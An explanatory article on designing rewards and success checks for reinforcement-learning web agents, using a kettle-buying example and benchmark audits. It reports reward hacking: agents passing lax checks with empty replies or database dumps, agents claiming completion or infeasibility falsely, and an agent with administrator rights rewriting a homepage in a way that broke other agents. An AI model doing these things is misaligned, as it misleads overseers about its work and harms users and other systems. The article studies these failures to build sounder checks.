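# Reward design for web agents: terminal rewards, progress shaping and how shaped signals are exploited

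## What a reward for a web agent is made of

A web agent is a model that carries out tasks on websites for a user, such as buying a product or booking a flight. It works through a browser, clicking links and typing into forms. Developers usually start from a large language model, which has already learned something about what search boxes and checkout pages are for, and improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely.

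Websites do not come with a built-in reward, so someone has to decide what counts as success, whether anything short of success earns a reward and which behaviour is penalised, and then write those rules in code. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rank reward design among the most consequential choices in training language models with reinforcement learning, because the reward directly determines which behaviours the model learns. If the code rewards something that merely tends to accompany a finished task, an agent can learn to produce it without finishing the task. Researchers call this failure reward hacking or proxy exploitation.

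### The kettle task

Take a test shop: a working online store that the training team runs on its own servers, with invented customers and no real money. The agent receives this instruction:

> Buy the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres, send it to the home address, and order nothing else.

It has 30 steps, a step being one action in the browser. Success pays 1 and failure pays 0.

A person would finish this in a few minutes, but the reward is hard to write because the sentence sets several conditions. An attempt can meet some, miss others, and still end on an order confirmation page. For example, the agent may send the right kettle to the office, send a 1.2-litre kettle to the right house, or buy the right kettle along with a descaling kit that it added to the cart by mistake.

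### From a website to a learning problem

The backend state is the site's own record of orders, carts and customer profiles, which the agent never sees directly. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains small agents on computer-generated websites, describes the full state at any moment as the current page, the database, the session variables (such as who has logged in) and the history of past actions. In its setup, the site renders what the agent sees from the first three, and the agent gets only that rendering and the user's instruction.

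So the agent has only a partial view. A results page in the test shop might list kettles with their prices but not their capacities, and it does not show which orders already exist under the customer's name. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a simulated store for training agents, accordingly treats shopping as a partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent has to act without seeing the whole state.

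The actions are ordinary browser operations. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, give their agents seven: click, type, fill in a field, select an option, scroll, hover and do nothing. Yao and colleagues allow only two, a text search and a choice among the buttons on the page. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,800 successful attempts on their generated sites and found that most steps involved navigating, reading, scrolling and editing text, while only a few changed records in the backend. In the kettle task, those few would be adding the kettle to the cart, perhaps changing the delivery address, and placing the order.

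The policy is whatever picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. For a web agent, it is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible output and samples one. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines an action as a single token, the fragment of text that a language model produces in one step, while Vattikonda and colleagues count a whole response as one action. The larger unit suits reward design better because the shop can change only when the browser carries out a command.

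A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first page until the agent stops or runs out of steps. The rewards along a rollout add up to the return, and training looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The sum may count later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, a correct purchase returns 1 whether it happens at step 10 or step 28. With γ = 0.95, the earlier purchase returns 0.95⁹, about 0.63, and the later one returns 0.95²⁷, about 0.25. Discounting therefore favours fast rollouts even without an explicit rule about speed. Yang and colleagues report that work on language models commonly sets γ to 1, since every attempt has a finite length. But for web tasks, Vattikonda and colleagues sampled 1,370 training configurations and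 found that the discount rate needs careful tuning. The kettle task uses γ = 1 by default.

### Why the agent sees the page while the reward may read the records

After training, the agent will work on sites whose databases it cannot open. An agent that could query the orders table during training would learn to rely on that access and fail on real shops. The reward, however, is used only during training, on a site the team owns, so its author can use the best evidence available, including the database.

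The page is weaker evidence than the shop's records. A thank-you message suggests that an order went through, but it may not show which kettle the agent ordered, where the shop will send it, or whether the agent placed another order earlier. A query on the orders table shows all of this. The page and the records can also contradict each other, which Zhang and colleagues list among the typical defects of websites generated by language models.

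Hiding the check from the agent also prevents the agent from reading off what the check looks for. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the policy never receives the backend state or the conditions for completion. *WebShop* similarly computes the reward from product attributes that the agent cannot see. However, Yao and colleagues extracted those attributes from product titles and descriptions, so an agent that reads the pages carefully has a fair chance of working them out.

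If a kettle's capacity is in the database but no page displays it, the agent can search sensibly and still fail the kettle task, and training will then discourage sensible searching. Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks no agent could finish because of a broken link, a missing button or an inconsistent record. On 500 websites generated by a language model, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed before any repairs. Checking and repairing the sites raised the share to 94.8%.

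The team cannot access a live website's records, so it usually relies on a model judge, a language model that reviews the agent's actions and what the pages showed and decides whether the rollout succeeded. The judge's evidence again comes from the pages, so it has the weaknesses just described.

### The four parts

Zhang and colleagues use a reward that contains every part a designer is likely to need. With some of the letters changed, the reward for one step is

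r = S + α(Φ after − Φ before) − βE − η

S is the success check, a program or judge that checks whether the agent has done the task. It contributes 1 if so and 0 otherwise. A success reward given once, at the end of a rollout, is a terminal reward.

Φ is the potential, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the task has progressed. It is calculated from progress markers, which are checkable conditions that hold once part of the task is done, such as "a kettle of at least 1.5 litres is in the cart". Zhang and colleagues give each marker a weight, and Φ is the weighted share of markers that currently hold. Each step earns the agent α times the change in Φ, so an agent that empties its cart loses what it gained by filling it.

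E is 1 when the agent triggers a penalty and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the deduction. Zhang and colleagues penalise only record changes that the site rejects, such as an order without a delivery address. Other designs penalise runs of failed actions, or risky actions such as a payment the user did not authorise.

The last term, η, is the step cost, the same small deduction for every step whatever the agent does in it.

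Only S represents the goal. The markers are a form of shaping, meaning they are there to speed up learning, and the step cost discourages unnecessary steps. A penalty for repeated failed clicks is also a training aid, but one for an unauthorised payment protects something the user cares about whether or not the kettle arrives. Many systems omit most of these terms. Vattikonda and colleagues reward success with 1 and failure with −1, and Yang and colleagues describe zero reward at every intermediate step as typical for language models.

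### What makes a reward auditable

A reward is auditable if a reviewer can trace every amount back to a recorded event and a written rule. For the kettle task, the trace might contain entries like these.

| Recorded event | Written rule | Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart record gains a 1.7-litre kettle | Pay for the rise in Φ when a marker comes to hold | Progress marker | +α × rise in Φ |
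| The shop refuses an order that lacks an address | Deduct for each refused change to the records | Penalty | −β |
| The browser carries out any action | Deduct the same amount for each step | Step cost | −η |
| The orders table holds one order, for the cheapest qualifying kettle alone, addressed to the home | Pay when all conditions of the task hold | Success check | +1 |

With such a trace, a reviewer can find the line that made a rollout score surprisingly well. Two people who apply the rules to the same log must also arrive at the same total. A model judge that returns "good progress, 7 out of 10" fails this test, because its log records the 7 but no rule for recomputing it. A traceable reward can still reinforce the wrong behavior, but a reviewer can find the mistake in the rules.

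All of this depends on the records being sound. The simulator of Zhang and colleagues commits a lasting change only if it belongs to a declared operation, such as adding to a cart, alters only the fields that operation may change, and passes a validation step. Otherwise it keeps the old state and logs a violation. When they removed the validation, the rate of inconsistent records after such operations rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the trained agents' success rate fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. These were very small models, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on simulated sites, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large language models. The direction is unsurprising, since a reward based on corrupted records can reward an agent for things that did not happen.

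### From reward to training signal

To learn from a rollout, a training method needs to know whether it went better or worse than expected. That difference is the advantage. Group-relative training estimates it by running the same task several times and scoring each rollout against the others. The best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and uses the formula

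advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the agent attempts the kettle task 8 times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the two successful rollouts more likely, including any unnecessary detour on the way to the right kettle, and everything it wrote in the other six less likely. Giving a reward of −1 for failure instead of 0 would not change the advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In an all-fail group, where no rollout succeeds, a terminal reward of this kind gives every rollout an advantage of zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, includes the small constant that keeps the formula from dividing by zero when this happens.

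*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which normally relies on a learned value function to predict the remaining return from the current state. GRPO drops that function and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, often draws far more samples per task, since it relies only on comparisons within the group.

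### Where programmed web rewards came from

Simulated games had given reinforcement learning a supply of tasks with a built-in score, and in *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted something similar for the web. They needed a large and varied set of tasks with well-defined rewards, and the tasks had to stay reproducible while real websites kept changing. They had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate the answers on real sites with keyboard and mouse, then stored the web traffic so that an approximate copy of each site could run offline. They also built MiniWoB, a collection of miniature web pages, each with a short task, such as clicking a particular button, and a script that scores the result.

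Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) addressed the weakness of such rewards in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. When reward is sparse and the agent never stumbles on a successful sequence of actions, learning stalls, and in a task like booking a flight one mistake can spoil the whole sequence. They used human demonstrations to guide what the agent tried, without changing the reward. Their extended set of tasks, MiniWoB++, is still in use. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), which trains on it, describes a reward that is positive only when the agent completes the task, negative otherwise, and smaller the more steps a success took. Web rewards have thus included a success check and a preference for speed from early on.

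*WebShop* increased the scale to something like a real store, with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions. When the agent buys a product, a program compares the product's type, attributes, options and price with the instruction and computes a reward between 0 and 1, giving partial credit for a near match. The best model in 2022 fully succeeded on 29% of the instructions, compared with 59% for human experts.

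Later benchmarks use fuller websites and longer tasks. WebArena runs working copies of several kinds of site, and WorkArena covers routine tasks in business software. MiniWoB++ is still used for experiments that take little compute. Vattikonda and colleagues used 30 of its tasks, which a good policy finishes in 2 to 5 steps, and 33 from WorkArena, which take 3 to 10. In a newer approach, used by Zhang and colleagues, software generates the sites along with the records and conditions used to compute the reward.

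The 2017 project also has a commercial successor, ChatGPT agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the team behind it used the codename "World of Bits 2" for the part that operates a computer. The team trains the agent by letting it experiment with its tools and grading the result. Isa Fulford, a team member, said the model must already be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning starts.

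## Writing the check that decides whether the task succeeded

The success check scores each finished rollout 1 or 0. A false positive is a failed rollout that the check passes, and a false negative is a successful rollout that it rejects. Precision is the share of passed rollouts that succeeded, and it is low when the check is too lax. Recall is the share of successful rollouts that the check passes, and it is low when the check is too strict.

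Evidence of success can come from the agent's final answer, the page where it stopped, the site's records or a model judge, and benchmarks often combine these. *Surfer 2* (2025), which tests an agent on WebArena's 812 tasks, lists a match on the final URL, a required element on the final page and a majority vote of five model judges. In the kettle task, each kind of evidence has its own typical errors.

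| Check | What it reads | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The agent's last message | "I have ordered the kettle", when no order exists | A true report in words that the check does not expect |
| Address or page content | The last page of the rollout | A confirmation page for a 1.2-litre kettle | The right order, after which the agent opened another page |
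| Backend state | Orders, carts and profiles | A side effect that no condition covers | A second, equally cheap kettle that the author overlooked |
| Model judge | The instruction, the actions and some of the pages | A kettle still in the cart that the agent describes as bought | A correct order whose confirmation the judge overlooks |

### Matching the answer's text

Text matching suits tasks that ask a question, such as which kettle is the cheapest. The strictest version accepts only the expected words. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebArena, where the task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence ending with "Acadia National Park" fails because its answer contains more than the name.

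A looser version accepts any reply that contains the expected words. It accepts the full sentence, but also a reply that lists every park in the state or says the answer is not Acadia. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness in τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. An agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by copying the entire database into its reply.

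ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a corrected release of WebArena, replaces the free-form sentence with a small structured record. For a question about monthly orders, the agent returns a list of months and counts. The checking program converts "Jan" and "January" to the same value before comparing the list with the expected answer. This works only if the instruction states the format. Zhu and colleagues count a reply that ignores a stated format as a real failure, which seems fair, since the agent could have followed it.

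The check for a purchase task needs to examine more than the agent's text, because an agent can report success without having bought anything. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 failed rollouts by GPT 5.5, which took notes on its progress as it worked. In 7 of them, it had recorded the task as 100% complete.

### Matching the address or the page

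A check on the final page can confirm that the agent reached a given address or that a given element is present. This is enough for a task such as "open my to-do list". When a task requires more than reaching a page, the check passes agents that stop too early. ServiceNow's documentation describes an agent that should retrieve some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original WebArena check looked only at the page, so the agent passed. The new version also requires the agent to declare whether it was retrieving, changing or navigating, and this agent fails.

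False negatives come from changes to the site. Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks whose Chrome section uses live websites. The checks located elements by their position or label in the page code, and redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. As a result, the benchmark understated the success rate of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points.

ServiceNow records the traffic between the browser and the site and checks for a particular request and the site's response to it, so that grading doesn't depend on page layout. A team can also use the recording to regrade old rollouts without running the site again. But a different request may produce the same outcome. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares a browser agent with one that calls the site's API directly. The traffic check requires a request from a browser,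 so the comparison needed a different grader, which checked the answer or the resulting state of the site on 581 tasks.

### Querying the records

The kettle check can use the test shop's database. The team saves a copy before each rollout. Afterwards, a program compares the copy with the current records and returns 1 only if all five of the following conditions hold.

| Condition | Wrong outcome that passes if the condition is missing |
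|---|---|
| Exactly one new order exists | No order at all, or the correct order placed twice |
| The order contains only the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres | A 1.2-litre kettle, a dearer 1.7-litre kettle, or the right kettle with a descaling kit |
| The quantity is one | Three of the right kettle |
| The delivery address is the customer's home | The right kettle, sent to the office |
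| No other record has changed | The right order, plus a newsletter subscription or a deleted payment card |

An agent can pass without ordering anything if the program only loops over new orders and checks that each one contains the right item, has a quantity of one and goes to the home address. If there are no new orders, none can violate these rules, so the program returns 1. Requiring exactly one new order prevents this.

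The program should take the home address from the saved copy, not from the current profile. Otherwise an agent could change the customer's home address to the office, send the kettle there and satisfy the address condition. The rule against other changes would also catch this case, but a second, independent safeguard is useful.

That rule also needs a list of exceptions. A normal purchase reduces the stock count, empties the cart and creates a payment record, so a check that allows none of these changes rejects every correct rollout. If two kettles tie for the lowest price, the check should accept the purchase of either one. More generally, Zhu and colleagues say that the check should accept every end state a successful agent could reach, and that it should inspect records unrelated to the task as well as related ones. They add that the required state should be complex enough that an agent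 cannot reach it by a trivial change.

Some errors come from ambiguous instructions. "Cheapest" might refer to the price of the kettle or to the total with delivery, and an agent that picks the unintended reading fails even though it could not have known which was meant. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of another popular benchmark, found similar ambiguity in that benchmark's tasks. For the kettle task, the team could give every kettle the same delivery charge, so that both readings lead to the same product.

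### Partial credit for a near match

*WebShop* calculates its partial credit with this formula:

score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price condition) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The type match is a number from 0 to 1 that drops when the product is clearly the wrong kind. An attribute is a property such as "waterproof", and an option is a choice such as size or colour. The price condition is 1 if the product costs no more than the instruction allows and 0 otherwise, so the denominator includes + 1 for it.

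We can apply this to the kettle task by treating the capacity as one requested attribute and setting the price limit at the price of the cheapest qualifying kettle. There are no options, so the denominator is 2. The right kettle scores 2/2 = 1. A cheaper 1.2-litre kettle meets only the price condition, so it scores 1/2 = 0.5. A more expensive 1.7-litre kettle meets only the capacity condition, so it also scores 0.5. The right kettle sent to the office scores 1, because the formula has no term for the address.

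A graded score is appealing because it can distinguish between failures. Even when every attempt in a group fails, a nearly correct purchase scores higher than an empty cart, so the model still has something to learn from.

But a graded score changes which strategy is best. Suppose an agent can score 0.5 every time by buying the first cheap kettle it finds. It can also open every product page, which leads to the right purchase in 40% of rollouts and runs out of its 30 steps in the rest. Careful searching scores 0.4 on average, so the graded score favours the careless purchase. A binary check gives the careless purchase 0 and favours searching. A kettle that meets only some of the requirements is no use to the customer, so the kettle task keeps the binary check. Partial credit makes more sense where a near match has value, for example when the user asks for ten facts and the agent finds eight.

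### How well rules and model judges agree with people

A model judge can stand in for records that the team cannot read, and it also saves the team from writing conditions for each task. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write a list of facts to check for each of about 292,000 training tasks on more than 127,000 websites, too many for anyone to write checking programs by hand. Training on these tasks raised an agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had not encountered before. However, the test tasks used the same kind of machine-written list, so errors in the lists could also affect the measured gain.

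Lù and colleagues measured how often judges are right. They collected 1,302 rollouts by four models on five benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. For each rollout, experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. When two experts labelled the same rollout, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' own rules. The table covers the rules and some of the judges. Three of the judges received the accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements on the final page.

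| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, which reads a summary of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the rollouts each judge passed had failed. The rules passed fewer failures but rejected 44% of the successful rollouts. They missed a larger share of successes for some agents than for others, which changed the agents' ranking. On WebArena, experts put the success rate at 42.3% for GPT-4o and 33.3% for Qwen2.5-VL, while the rules put it at 25.6% for GPT-4o and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-VL.

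One mistake by the judge, GPT-4o, could easily occur in the kettle task. The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added it to the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased and passed the rollout. Checking an orders table would have caught this mistake, because no order had been placed. In other cases, the agent falsely claimed in its reasoning to have done something, and the judge repeated the claim.

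Side effects were even harder to judge. Across the different inputs the researchers gave a GPT-4o mini judge, experts found side effects in at most about 7% of the rollouts it flagged for them. A judge of this kind cannot replace a check that no other record has changed.

### Newer judges

These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests newer judges on 292 of the same rollouts, taken from WebArena, WorkArena and VisualWebArena. The judges that write out a verdict had a precision of 77% to 89% and a recall of 35% to 65%. These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the subset is different, but these judges behave much more like hand-written rules, passing fewer failures and missing more successes. They now detect repetition well, with F1 scores (an average of precision and recall) of 84% to 90%, but still detect side effects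 poorly, with scores of 27% to 34%.

A judge's design matters as well as the model it uses. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, scores the criteria against them, and separately checks for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in the cart. On 106 rollouts labelled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of the failed ones, while two earlier judges, WebJudge and the one from the WebVoyager benchmark, passed 40% and 60%. However, it rejected 31% of the successful rollouts, compared with 12% for each of the earlier judges.

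Putting a stronger model into an older judge design helped less. On a set of 140 rollouts, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge cut the share of failures it passed from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier passed only 1% of failures on this set, but its developers had refined it on those same rollouts, so the earlier 8% figure is the better estimate. Both sets of rollouts came from a single agent, Fara-7B.

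Part of the remaining disagreement is about what success means. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 finished rollouts that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. They also showed the Universal Verifier's reasoning to their annotators, who then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation in some cases, but people evidently miss failures in long rollouts too. A team that wants to measure its own judge's accuracy should write down what counts as success before labelling starts.

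Judges do better on narrow questions. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports that judges agreed with people in 88% to 97% of cases on three specific questions about web agents' rollouts, with 100 cases per question. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) gave a judge the correct answer to compare with the agent's, and its verdicts matched those of humans in 48 of 50 cases. Most of the agent's answers were wrong, which made the judge's task easier. For the kettle task, "does the confirmation page show a delivery to this address?" is a safer question than "did the agent succeed?"

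A judge also needs input that shows the failure. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct rollouts of a simulated support desk. A judge that received only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the original, correct rollouts at the same rate because its input was identical. When it received every step and an instruction to check each one, it perfectly separated the faulty rollouts from the correct ones. Testing a judge only on failures can therefore overstate its ability to detect them.

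### Why false positives do more harm in training

A false positive in a benchmark makes the score somewhat too high but doesn't change the agent, and a later review can correct the score. In training, the agent learns from the error. Suppose it attempts the kettle task 8 times, and the check passes one correct purchase and one wrong one, a 1.2-litre kettle. Each has an advantage of +1.73, so the update strengthens the wrong purchase as much as the right one. The next batch then contains more wrong purchases for the check to pass. If buying the first kettle on the page is easier than comparing capacities, the agent can learn to do that faster than it learns to compare them.

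False negatives also harm training. If both purchases were correct and the check rejected one, the rejected rollout would have an advantage of −0.38 and the other +2.65. Training would discourage some correct behaviour, but other correct rollouts would still receive the reward, so the usual effect is slower learning. A consistent false negative is worse because it can steer the agent away from a whole class of valid solutions. Lù and colleagues weigh the two errors similarly, ranking judges by precision and treating recall mainly as a matter of how much data a method wastes. They argue for this but don't test it in a training run.

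The share of passed rollouts that are actually failures also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a new agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. At the Universal Verifier's error rates on the 106 rollouts, the judge would pass 69 successes and 72 failures, so more than half of the rewarded rollouts would be failures. If the agent succeeded in 500 attempts, the judge would pass 345 successes and 40 failures, and about 10% of the rewarded rollouts would be failures. A judge that looks accurate on a capable agent may therefore give a poor training signal to a weak one. One response is to train a judge specifically for the task, as the WebRL project did. These figures also assume fixed error rates, which is optimistic because an agent may learn to influence the judge through what it writes.

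### What audits of existing checks found

WebArena has had more scrutiny than most benchmarks, and reviewers have found that its checks fail some successful runs and pass some unsuccessful ones. *WebArena Verified*, the research behind the ServiceNow release, audits all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and replaces the loose text matching. On the agent it tested, false negatives fell by about 11%. Gan and colleagues reviewed every rollout that the original check had failed in four GPT 5.5 experiments on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version with 165 tasks, and found 47 real successes. The check had missed 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes, depending on the experiment, often because of an answer's format or because the agent had stopped in an unexpected way. They did not review the rollouts that had passed, so their figures don't measure false positives.

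Zhu and colleagues looked for false positives. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks whether a task is fair, whether its check is sound and whether known weaknesses are disclosed with the published results. They applied it to ten well-known benchmarks and found faulty checks in seven. WebArena's checks inflated agents' scores by 1.4% to 5.2% because the text matching ignored surplus content and the benchmark relied on an unvalidated model judge.

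They found that an agent that returns empty replies scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. This is because 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the check passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end. WebArena had a similar flaw, because its judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

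### Tasks that cannot be done

Impossible tasks also get into training by accident. A product sells out, a page breaks or a language model invents a task that the website does not support. About half the tasks on the generated sites described in the first section were impossible before repairs. Bai and colleagues warn that one large collection of synthetic tasks may include impossible ones, yet WebGym includes 128,499 tasks from that collection. Zhu and colleagues recommend proving that a task is possible with a scripted solver that completes it.

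If every kettle in the test shop that holds at least 1.5 litres has sold out, a check that uses only the five conditions gives every rollout 0, even one in which the agent searches thoroughly, buys nothing and explains why. Training on this group of rollouts therefore doesn't favour that behaviour over buying a 1.2-litre kettle. Rewarding any rollout that leaves the records unchanged would repeat the mistake in τ-bench.

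A better check has an explicit "cannot be done" outcome. ServiceNow's version replaces the catch-all "N/A" with separate codes for different reasons, including a nonexistent item, a lack of user permission and an action the site does not allow. For the kettle task, the program can check the saved database to see whether a suitable kettle was in stock. If one was, the agent earns 1 only by meeting the five conditions, and it earns 0 for claiming there was none. If none was, the agent earns 1 for reporting that the item was not found and leaving the orders, cart and profile unchanged.

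The records matter here because a judge may accept a false claim that a task is impossible. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent found the driving time it was looking for but reported the task as infeasible, and the judge passed it.

The share of impossible tasks needs a limit too. If they make up 10% of the training set, an agent that always reports failure earns an average reward of 0.10. An agent that attempts every task and never reports failure earns 0.9 times its success rate on the possible tasks. Until that success rate exceeds about 11%, always reporting failure earns more. A team can start with only possible tasks and add impossible ones once the agent completes a reasonable share of the possible ones. It can also make the failure report harder to guess by requiring a fact the agent can only find by looking through the shop, such as the largest kettle in stock.

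## When a terminal reward alone is enough

The success check can serve as the whole reward. This leaves the agent little to exploit, because it earns nothing without passing the check, but it can still pass in an unwanted way. In one WorkArena task, Vattikonda and colleagues wanted an agent to order hardware through a catalogue. The agent had administrator rights and instead edited its homepage to link straight to the order form. The order passed the check, and the altered page then caused other agents to fail.

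A bigger drawback is that an agent that always fails gets no information about what to change. Whether a terminal reward is enough therefore depends largely on how often the agent already succeeds.

### How many groups carry no signal

Suppose the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and group-relative training runs G independent rollouts of it. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, and all succeed with probability pᴳ. In both cases the rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the group is dead, meaning the model learns nothing from it. With G = 8, the shares are as follows.

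| Success probability p | All fail | All succeed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 66% | 34% |

If the untrained model completes the kettle task in 5% of attempts, every attempt fails in two-thirds of its groups, and those groups provide no training signal. At 1%, the team has to run about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts, to get one with a success. All-success groups matter less, since the agent can already do the task. But such a group may contain both a direct purchase and one with ten unnecessary steps, and training won't favor the direct one because both receive the same reward.

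Tasks with the same average success rate can differ in how often a whole group of attempts fails. If ten tasks each have p = 0.05, 66% of groups fail entirely. If one task has p = 0.5 and the other nine have p = 0, the average is still 0.05, but 90% of groups fail entirely and the agent gets no reward on nine of the tasks.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of dead groups while training models on mathematics problems. The share ranged from 28% to 45%, and the usual loss and accuracy curves did not show it. Across 245 training configurations, the share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy directly, so a high share is a useful warning but may not be the cause of a poor result.

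The share of advantages close to zero can also rise during training. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained agents to operate phone apps, rewarding each action rather than the whole task. The share rose from 14% to 48% as the model's choices became more predictable and more groups were entirely right or entirely wrong.

### Web agents trained on success alone

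Binary terminal rewards have still produced large gains. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained open models on WebArena's sites. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the same sites and a simpler method, and Bai and colleagues trained on WebGym's live websites. The table compares success rates before any training with those at the end.

| System | Base model | Test | Before | After |
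|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite | 4.8% | 42.4% |
| WebRL | GLM-4-9B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 43.0% |
| WebAgent-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | 33.9% |
| WebAgent-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena-Lite | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| WebGym | Qwen3-VL-8B | Tasks on 1,167 unseen websites | 26.2% | 42.9% |

None of these systems relied on the terminal reward alone. Qi and colleagues had few training tasks and no program to check success on new ones, so they trained a language model to do it. The model takes the instruction, the agent's past actions and the final page as input, and the reward is 1 if it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". After each phase of training, WebRL generates new tasks from the ones the agent failed and matches their difficulty to the agent's current ability, so that it keeps succeeding at some of them. To prevent forgetting, WebRL limits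 how far the agent can drift from the previous phase's version and reuses some earlier rollouts. MiRA, which the next section discusses, builds on WebRL.

Wei and colleagues used WebArena's own checks, 647 training tasks and a version of GRPO adapted to many steps, without the trained judge, generated tasks or stored rollouts. But they first trained the model to imitate 9,460 recorded demonstrations, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 6.1% to 20.0% before reinforcement learning. When they skipped the demonstrations, reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse. They suggest that the untrained model often wrote incomplete commands and so rarely earned a reward. Their best result beats WebRL's with the same base model by 2.4 percentage points, or 4 of the 165 test tasks, so the simpler method is about as good but not clearly better.

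Bai and colleagues began with a stronger model that succeeded in about a quarter of attempts. Their algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and doesn't use failed ones. It still learns from a task when every attempt succeeds, because it doesn't compare rollouts within a group.

They also changed the prompt, the training data and the step limits. The prompt told the model to keep notes from page to page, and training helped much less without those notes. They removed from the training data any step that left the screen unchanged, even if the rollout succeeded. This goes slightly beyond a pure terminal reward because it judges individual steps. Cutting the step limits from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30 for easy, medium and hard tasks raised the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%. A shorter limit can also hurt, because a task that needs 25 steps can't be completed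 in 20.

### Demonstrations first

Vattikonda and colleagues tested how much demonstrations contribute. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempted the training tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter one learned to imitate its successful rollouts. They compared imitation, reinforcement learning and the two combined. In the table, "new goals" are new versions of the training tasks, and "new tasks" are ones the agent never trained on.

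| Training of the smaller model | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Demonstrations only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
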